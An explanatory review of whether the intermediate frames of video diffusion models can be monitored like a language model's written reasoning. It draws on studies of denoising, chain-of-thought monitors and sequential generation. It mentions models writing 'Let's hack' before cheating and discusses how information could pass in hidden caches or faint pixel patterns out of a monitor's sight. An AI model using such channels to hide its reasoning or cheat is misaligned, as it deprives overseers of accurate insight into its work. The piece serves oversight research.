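# Can the intermediate frames of video models serve as a monitorable reasoning trace?

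## Video models, reasoning traces and what a monitor needs

Video generation models are neural networks that produce short clips from a text prompt and, in many cases, a starting picture. Companies built them to make footage, but in 2025 researchers reported that some can also solve visual puzzles. For example, a model may be given a picture of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and asked to show the mouse walking to the cheese without crossing a wall. It may return a clip of the mouse doing so. The last frame shows the answer, and the intermediate frames, which fall between the starting picture and the last frame, look like a record of how the model found the route.

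Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second program, called a monitor, can read that text for errors or signs of misbehaviour. A reasoning trace is visible intermediate output that people read as a record of how a model reached its answer. If video could serve as one, a monitor could check a puzzle-solving model, or a robot that predicts video before it moves, by watching the frames. But a clip can look like step-by-step work for reasons that have little to do with how the model computed it.

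### How a model makes the clip

Most current video generators are latent diffusion models. *Veo*, Google's technical report on its Veo 3 model, briefly describes how this works. One network compresses video into a smaller numerical form (the latent). A second network, a transformer, starts from random noise and removes it over many passes until the latent of a clip remains. Wan, an openly released family of video models that works the same way, is a better source of detail.

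According to the technical report *Wan* (2025), the compressing network shrinks a clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining position. An 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 pixels becomes 21 time slices of 160 × 90 positions. The first slice holds only the first frame and each later slice holds four frames, so the intermediate frames do not exist separately while the model is working. The transformer then groups the positions into 2 × 2 patches, which gives 75,600 patches for the whole clip. The model takes the maze picture as a fixed condition. It pads the picture with blank frames, compresses the result and attaches it to the noisy latent, along with a mask that marks which frames to keep and which to generate. The text prompt enters separately, inside each transformer block.

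The noise removal follows a simple rule. During training the model sees mixtures of real clips and noise, which Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Memento*, write as

z_σ = (1 − σ) z + σ ε

Here z is the clean latent of the entire clip, ε is random noise, and σ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Given the mixture, the network learns to predict the difference v = ε − z, which points from the clip towards the noise. To generate a new clip, the model starts at σ = 1 and moves the other way in small steps:

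z_next = z_now + (σ_next − σ_now) · v

Each update removes some of the predicted noise because σ_next is smaller than σ_now. One such pass is a denoising step. At any step, subtracting σ · v from the current draft also gives an estimate of the finished video. If the prediction v were perfect, the noise would cancel and leave exactly z. Researchers can decode and view this clean estimate, usually written x̂0. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels. Wan's decoder processes the clip in order, and later frames don't influence earlier ones, but by then the denoiser has already determined what the clip will show.

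Each denoising step updates all the frames together, which is what matters most for the reasoning question. As Tian and colleagues stress, the transformer's attention mechanism also links every frame to every other, earlier and later, so the update to one frame depends on the current draft of all the rest. In the maze clip, the mouse's first turn and its arrival at the cheese take shape at the same time, and a rough draft of the arrival can influence the first turn. A language model, by contrast, fixes each word of its written reasoning before it produces the next, and every later word can depend on the ones already there. No frame of the maze clip is fixed in this way until the whole clip is done.

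### The chain-of-frames hypothesis

The comparison with written reasoning comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, by Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They generated 18,384 videos, mostly with Veo 3 and its predecessor Veo 2, on tasks the models had not been trained for. They observed that a video model changes a scene frame by frame, much as a language model extends a chain of thought word by word, and proposed the name chain-of-frames. They write in the main text that generating video "might enable" models to solve visual problems that need step-by-step reasoning, but a highlighted takeaway on the same page omits the "might".

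Veo 3 can solve mazes. The test used 50 random mazes of each size, with ten generated clips per maze. A program extracted the path of a red circle from the frames and rejected any clip in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Because the program checked the whole path and not just the ending, the clips it accepted are real solutions by a strict standard. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A maze in which a mouse had to reach cheese was harder, with a success rate of 0.17 over twelve attempts.

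The study only suggested that the frames carry the reasoning. It treated the system as a black box that included a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's request before the video model receives it. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, which makes it less likely that the rewriter solved them. The study did not examine the computation inside the video generator.

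Two of their results also fit poorly with a strong version of the hypothesis. Nano Banana, an image editor that draws the whole route into a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on the rectangular mazes, so a model can solve those without any intermediate frames. It failed entirely on irregular, hand-drawn mazes, where Veo 3 had some success. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, a prompt for an instant reflection worked better than a prompt to fill in the cells one by one (68% against 12% on random patterns, 48% against 32% on familiar shapes). The two prompts also differed in other wording, so this is not a clean test of whether visible steps help, and the team found that a step-by-step request does help with mazes. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the internals of open models, argues that the main computation happens along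 the denoising steps rather than the order of the frames.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) offers a more modest reading, treating a generated clip as an "inspectable hypothesis about the process" that a person can look at and test. It adds a warning that applies directly to monitoring: an intermediate video can be coherent but unsupported by the evidence, and may then make a later answer look better grounded than it is.

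### Why people monitor written reasoning

The case for reading a model's reasoning was made for text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. A developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely. Monitoring has already caught models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task.

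Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning may work. The first is necessity, which comes from how transformers are built. A transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers, and while it writes, results from the late layers can return to the early ones only through the text it has already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write out its reasoning even on tasks it could do without writing anything down. Monitoring that relies on this habit is weaker, because training could remove the habit and a model could learn to override it. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may contain only the harmless part, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

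There is good evidence that the text helps in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

Neither of the two reasons automatically carries over to video diffusion. In the case of necessity, a diffusion model also has a route from its late layers back to its early ones, but that route is the partly denoised latent, which passes from each denoising step to the next. The decoder produces the finished frames from the final latent. If a hard maze forces the model to store intermediate results outside its activations, the architecture suggests that it would store them in the series of latents, and nothing in the architecture requires those results to survive into the finished clip.

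Propensity is doubtful for a different reason. Korbak and colleagues think language models mostly use words in their reasoning the way people do because they learn from human writing. Video models learn from footage, where a mouse that starts in one corner and ends up beside the cheese has walked the distance in between. Because of this training, and because the prompt asks for a walk, the clip will tend to show one however the model found the route.

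Video models are also trained differently from reasoning language models. OpenAI's argument for trusting chains of thought rests partly on using reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought directly could weaken its connection to the model's actual decisions. Wan's training loss covers the latent of the whole clip, including the intermediate frames. This teaches the model to make every frame plausible, which doesn't necessarily make the frames useful as working notes. The frames may still be informative, but the case for reading them as a reasoning trace needs its own evidence.

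### Four properties that come apart

People use "transparent" for several different things, and the maze is a convenient way to pull them apart.

**Visibility** depends only on access. The trace is visible if the user receives the full clip, but not if a product returns just the last frame.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the output. Suppose the mouse pauses at a junction and then turns left. The pause is faithful if the model's activations represented a choice at that junction and this contributed to the route in the clip. It is unfaithful if the model chose the whole route at once and added the pause because mice in videos hesitate. Faithfulness is hard to establish even for text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure it directly, because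 nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

**Legibility** is how well a reader can follow the trace. Emmons and colleagues score it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), and a confused or mistaken chain of thought can still get a 4 if a person can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A clip in which the mouse dissolves into a smear halfway through has poor legibility. If the mouse instead vanishes from the corner and reappears by the cheese, every frame is clear, but the clip has poor coverage because it shows none of the route.

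**Monitorability** is how reliably a monitor can infer a stated property of the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's tests, Guan, Wang and colleagues insist that it depends on both the trace and the monitor reading it. A faithful chain of thought in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that cannot read French. A program that samples one frame per second may miss a wall crossing that any person watching the clip would see. The property has to be specific, such as "the mouse crossed a wall". Guan and colleagues also hold that monitorability does not require faithfulness, because it depends only on whether the monitor gets the property right.

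A clip can end correctly after invalid steps. In an example from *V-ReasonBench* (2025), a mouse reaches the cheese by passing through solid walls. That clip is visible and legible, and a competent monitor should be able to flag the crossing, but it is still unknown whether the clip is faithful.

### Separate evidence for separate claims

It is tempting to let evidence for one of these properties stand in for another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue against this with two case studies on language models. (Their own list of properties has no legibility. It includes localisability instead: whether researchers can pin a behaviour to a compact part of the network.)

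In the first case, from computer security, DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model with public weights, analysed code in 200 tasks and judged whether each sample was vulnerable. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and these detected with good accuracy whether the trace contained a given reasoning step. That result means little on its own, because a classifier given only the text did about as well. So they also suppressed the direction in the activations that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions.

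The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models that received the code, the trace, the final answer and even the reference answer. Its grades were exactly right 42% of the time, whereas always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a traced analysis that attributed a buffer overflow to embedded null characters. This mechanism is impossible because the C functions involved all stop at the same null character.

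The evidence on faithfulness is fairly weak. The change in verdicts falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051), and Li and colleagues do not claim to have validated the traces. The evidence on monitoring is stronger, because two humans given the same inputs agreed with each other moderately well while the jury barely agreed with either. At the least, a monitor's failure is poor evidence that the trace is unfaithful, because the monitor itself may be unreliable.

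In the second case, by contrast, Li and colleagues took 398 multiple-choice questions and, in one variant, added a false statement that an expert endorsed a wrong option. For example, the model correctly said that a passage by Pope Urban II on Jerusalem was about pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly sorted 22 selected cases, half of them swayed by the hint and half not. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the reasoning trace helped. Seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model, by copying activations from a run without the false hint into a run with it, found no compact site that controlled the behaviour. Most traces (73%) mentioned the expert, which shows that the model acknowledged the hint but not that the hint acted in the way the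 trace describes.

The maze task has the same problem. If we ask a monitor whether the mouse reached the cheese, it can score perfectly from the last frame alone, and we will wrongly attribute that score to the intermediate frames.

### Scoring a monitor

To compare monitors, Guan and colleagues use a score called g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases it doesn't flag. For example, if a monitor flags 80 of 100 maze clips with a wall crossing and passes 90 of 100 without one, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing at even odds gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

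Plain accuracy is misleading here because models misbehave at different rates. If only 5 clips in 100 contain a crossing, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate but useless, and its g-mean² is 0. F1, another common score, also changes with how rare the bad cases are, even when the monitor's two rates stay the same. g-mean² depends only on those two rates, so it allows a fair comparison between models.

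The drawback of this score is that it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get. If 10 of 1,000 clips contain a crossing, the monitor that scored 0.72 will catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. That may be acceptable if rejecting a clip only means generating another, but much less so if each alarm stops a robot.

Guan and colleagues also vary whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The equivalent for video is to compare a monitor that sees the whole clip with one that sees only the last frame. Without that comparison, we can't tell from a high score whether the intermediate frames helped the monitor.

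### The links to test

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim about overseeing video models depends on three links.

The first connects the model's computation to the frames. The model might work out the route through the maze in the order the mouse walks it, or it might settle the route some other way and then render the walk. Finding out which requires access to the drafts and activations, and ideally experiments that disturb them.

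The second runs from the frames to the output, which may be a last frame, a written answer or a robot's movement. For text, Korbak and colleagues suggest testing causal relevance by changing the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes too. This test is awkward to apply when all the frames of a clip form together, because the intermediate frames are never finished while the last one can still change. It fits better where a model produces frames in sequence, or where a separate system reads the video before it acts.

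The third link, from the frames to the monitor, is the easiest to measure. Researchers can have a monitor judge clips with known violations and compare its score with that of a monitor given only the endings.

Which links need support depends on the claim. Rejecting clips in which the mouse walks through a wall requires only the third link. Anyone claiming that the frames show how the model found the route also needs evidence for the first link, which no score on the third can provide.

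## Where a diffusion video model settles its answer

A commercial video service returns only the finished clip, so nobody outside the company can watch the answer form. With open models such as Wan, researchers can stop at any denoising step and inspect the draft, damage it or restart from it. Several teams did this with mazes and puzzles in 2026. They agree that a route through a maze takes shape over the denoising steps, in all frames together, but disagree about how early it settles and whether the model is searching for the right answer in the early steps or just sharpening a blurry picture.

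### The clean estimate

The draft itself is hard to read because it is still partly noise. Researchers look at the clean estimate x̂0 instead. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, write it as

x̂0 = x_t − t · v(x_t, t)

where x_t is the draft and t the noise level (σ in the earlier formula). With a perfect prediction, v = ε − x_0, the noise cancels and the real clip x_0 remains:

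(1 − t) x_0 + t ε − t (ε − x_0) = x_0

When the model generates a new clip, there is no real clip behind the draft, so x̂0 is only an estimate. It is the video the model would produce if it jumped to the end in one step, using only its current prediction. Decoding it therefore shows where the model is heading. Because t multiplies the prediction, x̂0 depends heavily on that prediction at the start and hardly at all near the end. Wang and colleagues caution that the network never receives x̂0 during ordinary generation. Researchers compute it separately, and each step still passes the noisy draft to the next.

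It also matters what kind of guess this is. The training loss is a squared error, and the prediction that minimises a squared error is an average. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, uses this fact for image generators: a well-trained denoiser returns roughly the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. The algebra above carries it over to video, since averaging v over the possible clips also averages x_0. Suppose a draft of the maze clip fits a route to the left and a route to the right equally well. The ideal estimate then contains both at half strength, and a person who decodes it will see something like a double exposure with two faint mice. (Only roughly, because the averaging happens in the latent and the decoder can distort it.)

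### Several candidates in one draft

Wang and colleagues saw similar pictures. They decoded the clean estimate throughout denoising, mostly in VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on a large collection of synthetic reasoning puzzles. In one clip, a robot took both the upper and lower routes through a maze at once, until the upper one faded. In another, a plant had four faint paths to the four levels of a shelf before only the path to the first level remained. In a game of noughts and crosses, the early estimates highlighted several cells for the winning move. In a task to rotate an L-shaped piece, the estimate showed many orientations on top of each other.

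Wang and colleagues manually inspected 200 examples from the VBVR benchmark and real-world videos and found one of these patterns in 72% of them. The rest were mostly simpler tasks, where the model went straight to a solution. They call the process "chain-of-steps" and compare it to breadth-first search, a procedure that follows all branches of a problem in parallel and prunes the ones that fail.

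Several candidates in a draft don't show that the model is searching among them, because an average over possible clips would look the same whether or not it was. Wang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that ordinary blur and ghosting have no clear meaning, whereas these candidates are coherent and fit the task. They also counted more such candidates in VBVR-Wan2.2 than in general-purpose models. But an average of two sensible routes would also show two sensible routes. A model trained on puzzles will also give task-like outcomes more probability than one that wasn't, so its averages should contain more of them. Better evidence for search would be that the model drops candidates because they break the rules.

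### Small mazes settle within a few steps

Newman and colleagues measured when the final route first appears. They used Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a lake, and ran Wan2.2-14B for 40 denoising steps. For each decoded estimate they built a motion map: for every cell of the grid, they counted the pixels that differed from the background, added up over all frames. They then compared the map at a given step, m_t, with the map of the finished video, m_T, by cosine similarity:

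C = (m_t · m_T) / (‖m_t‖ ‖m_T‖)

A value of 1 means that motion has the same distribution over the grid in both maps, and 0 means that the maps share no cells. Over 163 mazes of size 4 × 4, the average was 0.93 at step 5 and almost 1 by step 10. The 0.93 is an average similarity, not the share of mazes that had settled. The map also ignores time, so an elf that walked the same route backwards would score close to 1. The measure therefore shows where the elf goes, but not the order in which the model worked that out.

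A second experiment tested how firmly the model had settled on a route. The team took the clean estimate at some step, added noise back to it and let the model finish denoising again. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25% (measured as one minus the similarity), even on larger mazes and when the restart came early. Clips that started from different random noise differed by 68%. Newman and colleagues conclude that the starting noise largely determines the route, and that anyone who wants a different route should draw a new seed.

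If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise, the picture and the prompt together determine the whole clip before the first step, which complicates the question of when a diffusion video model "decides". Researchers can still ask when the route becomes visible, or when it becomes robust to a disturbance. Khilar tests robustness by pausing an image generator, restarting it 12 times with fresh noise, and counting how often each class of object comes out. On small images, the choice between vehicle and animal settled earlier in generation than the choice between one animal and another, at about twice the noise level. Something similar may hold for mazes, where the rough course could settle early while the model can still change whether the elf clips the corner of a lake.

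Larger mazes seem to take longer. Inspecting the estimate at step 5 worked best on the smallest grids, but steps 10 to 15 were better on larger ones. HunyuanVideo-1.5, a second open model, which Newman and colleagues ran in a fast eight-step version, showed the same sharp early rise and plateau. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) relies on this pattern to read answers from early estimates, and Newman and colleagues use it to discard poor drafts before running them in full.

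The model seems to commit early without searching thoroughly. If its first steps compared routes and pruned the bad ones, most seeds should end on a good route, but a random seed solved 41% of the 4 × 4 mazes and only 2% of the 10 × 10 ones. In a few specially built mazes, the gift stood one cell from the elf, behind a lake tile, and the legal detour took four or five moves. Only 6% of clips took the detour, and the most common failure was to walk straight into the lake. The model had settled on a plausible movement towards the gift, with little sign that it had checked whether the rules allowed it.

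### Does later denoising correct mistakes?

Wang and colleagues also report self-correction. In one example, the number and arrangement of rotated cubes were wrong at the first step, but both were correct several steps later. They compare such cases to the "aha moments" in which a language model corrects an error in its written reasoning.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for this more systematically in *VGI-Bench*, a benchmark of 27 tasks in realistic scenes, such as packing a bag or driving a toy car through a maze. An automatic judge scores both the outcome and the process. For the denoising analysis, they used 117 task instances and four open models, including VBVR-Wan2.2. They decoded the video at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40 and labelled how the visible solution changed from each of these steps to the next. The table gives the percentage of instances with each label.

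| Change between steps | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→10 | 10→20 | 20→40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too unclear to judge | 69.2 | 41.9 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No change | 17.9 | 49.6 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 90.6 |
| Correct to wrong | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong to correct | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong to another wrong | 9.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 9.4 |

With 117 instances, 0.9% is a single case, so the 702 comparisons contain two corrections, five cases in which a correct solution became wrong, and 95 in which one wrong solution replaced another. Neither correction came after step 4. He et al. conclude that later steps mostly refine the early guess, even when that guess breaks the rules.

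This is strong evidence against frequent self-correction in these models, but weaker evidence about how successful clips reach the right answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that the models solve few instances, so a change is far more likely to lead to another wrong answer. It would be more useful to know what share of the clips that ended correctly had earlier been wrong. If only ten of the 117 clips ended correctly, two corrections could account for a fifth of them.

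Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a correction. Wang and colleagues include a case where a ball's four possible end points narrow to the right one. Under He and colleagues' labels, a draft with four end points may have no readable solution, so the narrowing would be labeled "too unclear to judge" rather than a correction. Most comparisons between steps 1 and 2 get that label, and Wang and colleagues see much of the exploration at this stage.

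The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because both teams studied VBVR-Wan2.2. Fine-tuning could still matter, since VBVR-Wan2.2 was fine-tuned on abstract puzzles and many of Wang et al.'s examples come from the corresponding benchmark, whereas VGI-Bench uses realistic scenes. He et al. pool the four models in their table, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model corrects itself more often than the others.

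Some of the difference in timing also comes from what each team measured. Newman and colleagues found the route almost fixed by step 10, yet in VGI-Bench a quarter of the solutions changed between steps 10 and 20. A motion map of a 4 × 4 maze records the rough course of one moving figure, while a label for a packing task can change because a single object ends up in the wrong place. Layout probably settles early, but the details that determine correctness can keep changing for longer, usually without improving.

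### Noise in one step and noise in one frame

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced some of VBVR-Wan2.2's intermediate latents with random noise. Replacing the latents of every frame at a single denoising step cut the model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame's latent at every step did much less harm. They conclude that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps rather than across the frames.

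Noise in all frames wipes out the whole draft, and with it the work of every earlier step. That would also ruin a clip that needs no reasoning, such as waves on a beach, so the collapse doesn't show that the steps contain reasoning. Noise in one frame leaves the rest of the clip intact, and Wang and colleagues explain that its effect is mild because the model can repair the damaged frame from its neighbours.

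This explanation weakens the stronger conclusion. If the mouse is at one end of a corridor in one frame and at the other end shortly afterwards, the frame between them adds little information. The test shows that no single frame is indispensable, but the frames as a group may still be. A fairer test would damage a whole stretch of frames, such as all those between two junctions.

Sensitivity to noise rose gradually and peaked around steps 20 to 30 of 50. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then the model has nearly finished pruning, so a disturbance destroys an almost complete solution. The peak may also reflect how many steps remain to repair the damage. An early draft is mostly noise, so wiping it is like starting again with a new seed. At step 25, the same damage removes a settled layout when only half the steps remain to rebuild it. The peak is therefore compatible with a route that settled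 at step 5.

Their layer-swapping test intervenes more cleanly but addresses a narrower question. The team ran the model on two scenes that differed in the target object, such as a cat and a bicycle, and copied the internal representation at one layer from one run into the other. At the first denoising step, swapping a single layer between roughly layers 15 and 35, out of 40, could reverse which object the model picked out. The effect peaked in the middle layers across ten pairs of objects and five seeds. This locates the information about which object to act on, but not where the model plans a route, since the test didn't require one.

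### Neither steps nor frames work like written reasoning

Tian and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of Wan2.2 on six tasks. When generating one ordinary clip, the models succeeded 16% of the time on average, whether they used 50 denoising steps or 200. This makes sense because 200 small steps from the same starting noise follow nearly the same path as 50 larger ones. Extra denoising steps therefore don't extend the model's reasoning as extra words can for a language model. The fine-tuned model also did worse on longer problems, adding two numbers correctly every time, five numbers 7% of the time and nine numbers never.

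Tian and colleagues found that training the model to write intermediate results, such as running totals and carries, into the frames of a single clip barely helped either, raising average success from 16% to 18%. In one multiplication, the notes were wrong from the second step onwards. In the maze task, however, a visible trail of visited cells raised success from 37% to 60%. Success rose substantially across the tasks only when the model also generated several short clips in turn, so that each result was final before work on the next began.

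The intermediate frames still matter. Wang and colleagues found that VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.685 with its usual clips of about 100 frames, 0.663 with 17 frames and 0.619 with five. A variant that dropped the intermediate frames after a few steps scored 0.581. Shorter clips also differ from the model's training clips, which may explain some of the drop in score. Even so, Wang and colleagues describe the frames as a "scratchpad" that holds information during denoising, which fits poorly with a flat claim that the frames are not part of the reasoning.

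### Frames that settle out of order

The most direct evidence about order comes from *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), which tracked a bouncing basketball as a small version of Wan2.1 generated the video. The paper used attention maps, which show how strongly each position in the video draws on the word "basketball". At first, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball, but these converged to one by about step 5 of 50.

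Some parts of the network produced maps that traced the ball's path clearly, but switching them off left the path almost unchanged. Switching off a small group of other parts made the path collapse. A pattern inside the model that looks like a plan may therefore have little influence on the result.

In one failed clip, the ball bounced in mid-air and then stopped. In the compressed video, where each frame stands for about four finished frames, frames 4, 8 and 10 settled first. At step 2, the leading candidate for the ball's position in frame 14 was physically sensible. At step 3, a higher position overtook it, because frame 10 had already settled nearby and the model's attention favours similar positions across frames. Li and colleagues report the same mechanism in their other failed clips. When they weakened this preference during the first five steps, the share of videos that passed a test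 of physical common sense rose from 29% to 40%, which supports their explanation.

In these models, then, the order of the frames is not the order of the computation. This result applies to generators that denoise all frames together, and the tests cover only a few open ones. If a mouse pauses at a junction halfway through the clip, the pause is not evidence that the model was choosing a route at that moment. The finished clip can still accurately show which route the model settled on, but any competing routes were visible only in the early estimates.

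## Models that generate frames in sequence

Some video models finish one stretch of frames before starting the next. The earlier frames are then an input to the later ones, much as a language model's earlier words are an input to its later ones. This makes the frames better candidates for a reasoning trace, but a model can also pass information from one stretch to the next without showing it in the frames.

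### Two causal graphs

Imagine a graph in which every frame is a point, and an arrow runs from one frame to another if the first can influence the second. When a model denoises a whole clip in one pass, arrows run between all the frames in both directions. In sequential generation, usually called autoregressive, they run only forwards. The model divides the clip into N chunks of a few frames each, and the probability of the whole clip becomes a product:

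p(z_1, …, z_N | c) = p(z_1 | c) · p(z_2 | z_1, c) · … · p(z_N | z_1, …, z_(N−1), c)

Here z_i is the latent of chunk i, and c is the prompt and the starting picture. The model samples each factor in a separate denoising run. It still denoises the frames within a chunk together, but a finished chunk no longer changes. If the mouse turns left in the second chunk, the third has to continue from there.

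In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) compared generating frames in sequence with denoising them all together. They trained models based on Wan's architecture to continue videos of five balls bouncing in a box. Each collision changes the conditions for the next, so a longer clip contains a longer chain of dependent events. To score a generated frame, they ran an exact simulator forward from the balls' positions and speeds five frames earlier and measured how far apart the two results were. This error grew with clip length when the model denoised all frames together, but stayed nearly flat when it generated one latent frame at a time. With a single ball, whose future position follows from a direct formula, both methods did about equally well, so clip length alone does not explain the growing error. Using more than about 50 denoising steps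 brought no consistent benefit.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. The first few frames determine everything the balls will do, so there is only one correct continuation. A perfect denoiser would return it at the first step, however noisy the draft, and later steps would not change it. The model must therefore fit any long calculation into one run through the network's layers or spread it over several chunks. The proof describes an ideal case, since real denoisers are imperfect and these models did improve with more steps, up to about 50.

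Sequential generation helps most when the order of the frames matches the order of the calculation. Diaz Chao and colleagues caution that the two orders may differ in mazes and puzzles. In a maze, the right first turn can depend on a dead end that the mouse would reach only much later.

### When a frame is a bottleneck

A frame is a bottleneck when all information about progress so far must pass through it to reach the next stage. Suppose one clip ends with the mouse at a junction, and a second run of the model receives only that last frame and the original prompt. Anything the second run uses from the first must then be in that frame. This is the visual counterpart of the necessity argument for written reasoning. The argument fails if the next stage can easily redo the earlier work. For example, a frame that shows both a long sum and its running total is a bottleneck only if the model can't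 add up the whole sum again.

Each stage can pass information to later stages through decoded pixels, which anyone can look at, or through internal states, which are hidden from viewers. For example, autoregressive models often cache the attention values they computed for earlier chunks and read from that cache directly when generating later ones. Later stages need the visible frames only for information passed through pixels.

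If the model computes its cache only from finished frames, the cache contains no hidden information, because an observer with access to the model could recompute it from those frames, just as a language model's cache can be recomputed from its text. Even then, the next chunk can draw on the entire history, so no single frame has to show the current state. If the cache also includes drafts that never become frames, it can contain a plan that doesn't appear in the visible clip.

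A model could in principle pass on information in faint pixel patterns that a viewer would miss, so the legibility of the frames also depends on how the model learned to put information in them.

### Writing the state into the picture

Memento, the method proposed by Tian and colleagues, uses only the pixel channel. To compute 9 + 5 + 6 + 8 + 3, for example, the model receives a picture of the sum and an instruction, and generates a short clip in which a new line, 14 + 6 + 8 + 3, fades in underneath. The last frame of that clip becomes the first frame of the next, which adds the line 20 + 8 + 3, and so on until only the answer is left. Each pass receives just this frame and the same instruction, with no step number or other memory, so only the picture shows which step comes next. Consecutive clips share a boundary frame, so four passes of 49 frames give 4 × 48 + 1 = 193 frames, the same length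 as the single clips in the comparison.

The model writes down information that an ordinary frame would hide. In multiplication, it writes the partial products and carries. In the dice task, it records the die's current position, and in the maze, it marks a trail of visited cells. For a bouncing ball, it draws a trail whose shape shows the ball's direction and speed. The model learns to write and read these notes from training videos that contain the correct ones. At test time, it receives only the first frame and the instruction, and has to produce the notes itself.

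Tian and colleagues tested the notes and the chain of passes separately and together. The table gives the fine-tuned Wan2.2 model's success rates, in percent, on four-step problems.

| Task | One clip | One clip with notes | Chain without notes | Memento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 | 4 | 0 | 93 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 12 | 14 | 73 |
| Dice rotation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Maze with waypoints | 37 | 60 | 46 | 89 |
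| Ball under gravity | 29 | 22 | 9 | 42 |
| Billiard ball | 7 | 9 | 1 | 29 |
| Average | 16 | 18 | 12 | 66 |

In the addition task the original sum stays on screen, so a later pass could in theory start again from the beginning, but the chain without notes never succeeded. This is good evidence that later passes use what earlier ones wrote. Limiting each pass to one step also matters. On sums with eight additions, eight passes with one addition each succeeded 93% of the time, while four passes with two additions each succeeded 16% of the time. LongCat-Video, a larger open model, also did better with Memento, averaging 70% compared with 21% for one clip.

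This gives a monitor three handover frames to check in a clip of 193. If one contains 14 + 6 + 8 + 3 and the next 21 + 8 + 3, the calculation went wrong between them, and the remaining passes will build on the error. The frames between two handovers are still generated together, so their order is no more informative than in an ordinary clip.

On eight-step problems, the method's average falls to 54% (a single clip scores 7%), and its score on the billiard task falls to 8%, because small errors in position and speed build up from pass to pass. More importantly, Tian and colleagues designed the notes by hand for each task and trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each combination of task and number of steps. They built a video model whose frames carry the computation, but this is little evidence about whether ordinary models use their frames this way.

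### Joining clips in a maze

Sometimes an ordinary frame contains everything the next stage needs. In the grid game Frozen Lake, a frame shows the elf, the gift and every lake, which is enough to plan the rest of the route. This makes it possible to chain clips without extra training or notes.

Newman and colleagues turned to chaining because single clips failed on long routes. Wan2.2 reliably solved routes of up to nine moves, but its success rate dropped sharply at around 10 to 12 moves and was below 10% from 13 moves on, even when a program picked the most promising drafts. On the 8 × 8 grids, success had a correlation of −0.81 with route length and almost none with lake density.

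They explain this by saying the clip is too short for the elf to finish walking. If so, the 12-move limit partly reflects the length of the clip, not only the model's reasoning. Memento offers a cleaner comparison because its single clip had 193 frames whether the problem had one step or eight, and its results still got worse with more steps.

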